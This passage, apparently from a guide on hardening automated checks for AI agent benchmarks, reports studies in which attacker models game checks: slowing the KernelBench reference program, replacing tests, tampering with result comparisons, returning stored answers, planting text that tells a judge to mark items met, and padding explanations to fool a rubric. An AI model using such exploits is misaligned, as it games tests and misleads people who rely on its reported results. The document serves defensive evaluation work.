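The solver can still catch mistakes in a repair that the saved solutions don't reveal. In one task, a repaired check accepted all 11 saved solutions but then rejected a new, correct one because the check no longer received a file that the solution needed. The fixer restored the file and kept the rest of the repair.

### Letting the attacker read the check

Zhong and colleagues let the hacker in the loop read the check's code, although the agents they want to defend against can't. This gives the weaker model an advantage. For example, the KernelBench score divides the reference program's running time by the submission's. Hackers that had read the check realized they could slow down the reference instead of speeding up their own program. Gemini 3.1 Pro never did this in 49 attempts without the code.

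When the loop had neither access to the code nor shared repairs, 52% of the known exploits still beat the finished check. Giving it access to the code but not shared repairs reduced this to 2%.

Zeng and colleagues first moved each check into a separate environment, where the agent can't write and which receives only a listed set of output files. They then ran the loop for up to 15 rounds with GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, attacked 102 Terminal Bench tasks at each stage:

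| Claude Opus 5 | Original check | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints succeed | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks using known exploits succeed | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks after reading the check succeed | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone stopped most of the known exploits, so the ledger's author should start there before looking for subtler ones. But as the third row shows, an attacker that can read the hardened check still succeeds more than half the time, and 81.1% of the time on KernelBench. Much of the remaining protection therefore depends on the agent not knowing what the check looks for. If the code leaks or the agent gets detailed feedback, the 12.1% figure no longer applies.

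The same experiment tested whether repeated searching is worth the extra work. In a simpler version, the hacker collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task, and the fixer then made a single repair. With the same safeguards for honest work, attackers that read the check succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Removing the safeguards lowered the attack success rate to 72.5%, but the pass rate for honest work fell to 83.0%.

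In one task, the hacker first replaced the tests, then tampered with the functions that compared results, and later supplied stored answers. It turned to each new method only after the fixer had blocked the previous one, so an attacker facing the original check had no reason to try the later ones. The full loop cost about $1.45 per task and the single repair $0.24, both cheap compared with paying people to do the same work.

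### Faults that a patch cannot fix

Across its ten benchmarks, BenchJack reported 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight kinds. All eight could occur in the ledger task:

| Kind of flaw | What it would look like in the ledger task |
|---|---|
| The agent and the check share an environment | The agent can edit the saved copy of the ledger |
| The answers are within reach | The list of planted errors is in a folder the agent can open |
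| The check runs code from the agent | The check executes formulas in the submitted file |
| The judge obeys text in the output | An explanation tells the judge to mark every item as met |
| Text matching is too loose | An explanation that lists every invoice number passes a search for the right one |
| The scoring logic has gaps | A crash while reading the ledger counts as "no faults found" |
| The check trusts results the agent could have written | The check reads the number of corrections from the agent's summary |
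| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | The agent can delete invoices that it only has to read |

The total of 219 flaws is a poor measure of their severity. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and a few of the benchmark-wide flaws were enough for near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks.

On the four benchmarks with the safest designs, repeated attack and repair cut the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit to below 10% within three rounds, and to zero on two of the benchmarks. This doesn't prove that no exploits remain, because the same system did the attacking and the measuring. In riskier designs, such as those where the agent and the check run in the same process, new exploits kept getting past the patches. Wang and colleagues conclude that those benchmarks need a redesign.

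### Confirming exploits and repairs by execution

In the work by Zhong and Zeng, a model usually decides whether a successful attack is really an exploit. Rajan instead ran the patches from 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks alongside the known correct fixes. A task counted as exploitable only if a patch passed the task's tests but gave a different result from the correct fix on at least one input.

The exploit rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were exploitable. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 exploitable tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%, and 35 different tasks in total. Both attackers had seen the first 30 lines of the correct fix. When Rajan withheld those lines, Sonnet 5.5's average fell to 32.0%.

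If only differences on inputs that the bug report describes count, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

Without this comparison, a fixer would also have blocked the correct patches, which made up 31% of those that passed when the attacker hadn't seen the answer.

Repairs need the same treatment. Running each model-written test on the correct solution removes the 61.9% that fail there, but it doesn't reveal tests that block nothing. In one experiment, a model judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks were fully repaired, while execution confirmed only one. Over four versions of the experiment, the judge said 92 times that a test would block its exploit. Execution could settle 61 of these claims:

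- 31 tests did what the judge said.
- 14 failed on the correct solution.
- 16 passed both the correct solution and the exploit.

Rajan's own software also failed without reporting an error. A later run overwrote a results file, so 19 of the 20 exploits that some of the repairs targeted were not the ones Rajan had confirmed.

For the ledger, three rules follow from this:

- Name the attacker, including the model and what it could see.
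- Repeat the attack several times and report each run, because one run can miss tasks that another exploits.
- Run every repair on both the exploit and the good solutions, and count a test that could not run as a failure.

Comparison with the clean ledger can confirm a wrong amount, but an accountant has to confirm an invented reason.

### Testing each accepted output

Attacks show what a check could let through, but not how much bad work it has already accepted from agents that weren't trying to cheat. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this by writing new tests for each run that passed. An agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for any that the run may have broken, and writes a test for each suspected fault. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the run fails it. A second agent then rejects tests for anything the description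 doesn't require.

TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs (34.4%) on five coding benchmarks, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Yao and colleagues also tried strengthening the tests before seeing any runs on three benchmarks, but this caught only 9.9% of the faulty runs there. This suggests that many faults depend on how a particular agent approached the task.

On the same three benchmarks, the full audit cost roughly $9 per passing run. A cheaper version audits a few runs of each task and tries the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72.4% of the faulty runs at 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. The cheaper version is therefore too unreliable to reject work automatically, though it could help decide which runs a person should review first.

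Even the full audit's figure is open to dispute. On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing runs. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from the same benchmark and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two studies used different runs, and Rajan calls the lower figure a minimum. But 542 of Rajan's patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, which is close to TestJack's rate. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about which differences matter. Models decided that in both studies, and having people judge a sample would be better.

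### The cost of a large repair

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how much work a thorough repair takes. The team repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded another 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work, but those hours seem to cover mainly the 200 tasks that two model-run audits had flagged, or about two hours per task, so the whole project probably took longer.

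The largest group of defects, 247 tasks, came from the grading software or its environment. In another 141 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions never stated. To check a revised instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the revision only if that solution passed. This engineer served the same role as the solver in the loop.

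The engineers fixed instructions but didn't write new tests, so they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks whose tests were too weak. Rajan later used Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the remaining 642 tasks and still found exploits in 23, including a program that was just a table of answers to the tested queries. The engineers had looked for problems by reading the tasks and studying failed runs. Studying failed runs is a good way to find checks that reject correct work, but finding checks that accept bad work usually requires trying to exploit them.

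### One round on the ledger criteria

Suppose the hacker corrects the 11 wrong entries by copying the values from the invoices, without working out how any of the errors arose. After the required amounts and invoice number, it gives the same reason for each correction:

"The clerk swapped two digits, entered the wrong date or chose the wrong category."

The rubric for transaction 118 has a mandatory item: the explanation must say that the clerk swapped two digits. The judge finds those words, quotes them and marks the item as met. The records don't contradict the sentence, because one of the three things it lists did happen. The explanation loses a point for a sentence that would fit almost any correction, but it still reaches the pass mark. The tester submits it five times, and it passes each time. The tester then asks an accountant, who agrees that it doesn't explain the error.

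The fixer adds a mandatory item: "The explanation names exactly one cause." This blocks the exploit, and all the saved good solutions still pass because each happens to name only one cause.

The solver then works on a newly generated ledger, in which one entry has both swapped digits and a wrong date. It correctly reports both causes, but its explanation fails the new item. The loop discards the repair and sends the fixer the reason.

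The fixer's second version reads: "The explanation states each cause as a fact, not as one of several possibilities, and the records support every cause it states."

| Explanation | Original rubric | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists three possible causes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Gives the one real cause | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Gives two real causes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

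The tester adds the three-cause explanation to the bad outputs and the two-cause explanation to the good ones, and the hacker starts again on the new rubric. For a real ledger, the rubric would also have to let the agent say that the records don't show the cause.

### When to stop

The loops by Zhong and Zeng can stop after three failed attacks in a row. That is a reasonable way to limit costs but weak evidence that the check is safe. By the formula for clean samples, the 95% upper bound on the attacker's success rate per attempt is 63% after three failures and about 10% after thirty, if the attempts are independent. Attempts by one model often resemble each other, so the true bound is probably higher.

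For the ledger, the tester could stop when all of these are true of one unchanged version of the criteria:

- Every null agent, defective mutant and saved exploit fails, and every reference solution passes.
- A new solver passes on several newly generated ledgers.
- An attacker at least as capable as the agent fails 30 times in a row, even though it can read the criteria.
- An attacker from a different company also fails 30 times.

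The tester should choose the number 30 before starting, and any repair should reset the count. Zeng and colleagues have a similar safeguard. In their loop, a check doesn't count as robust if any earlier attempt on the same version reached a passing score, even if a judge later decided the attempt was honest.

Many criteria will never meet this standard. After Zeng and colleagues had hardened their Terminal Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5 could still exploit 71.6% of them within three attempts if it read the check first. The tester may then have to test only with attackers that can't read the criteria, keep the criteria secret, and have a person review more of the accepted work. If the budget runs out while attacks still succeed, the tester should record that instead of calling the criteria robust. An exploit that the fixer can't block without rejecting good work also needs human review, or a change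 to the task.

### What to record and rerun

Before anyone uses the criteria, the tester should record:

- the exact version of the criteria, the checking code, the judge model and its prompt
- α and β, with the number and kinds of outputs behind each
- each attacker's model, instructions and access, with every attempt and its result
- each confirmed exploit, its repair, and the results of running the repair on the exploit and on the good solutions
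- repairs that the solver rejected, so that nobody reintroduces them
- exploits that remain open, and who reviews the work they could affect
- the reason for stopping

The record of rejected repairs would have helped in the KernelBench experiment. In one round, the fixer narrowed a shared repair because it blocked honest solutions. Two rounds later, it had copied the broader version back from other tasks.

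A change to the criteria or the judge calls for rerunning all the saved outputs, which is quick, and then a new search for exploits. When the agent changes, the saved outputs will mostly give the same verdicts as before, because the check hasn't changed. The tester needs new evidence instead:

- a new search for exploits, with the new model as the attacker
- new honest solutions from the new model
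- new human marks on a random sample of its work
- a review of the work that the criteria reject, as well as the work they accept

The last item can reveal checks that are too strict, though it is easy to skip because a better agent seems more likely to expose one that is too lenient. Dan and colleagues studied the failed runs of strong agents and flagged 39 tasks that an audit of the written material had missed. Some of those faults appeared only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.
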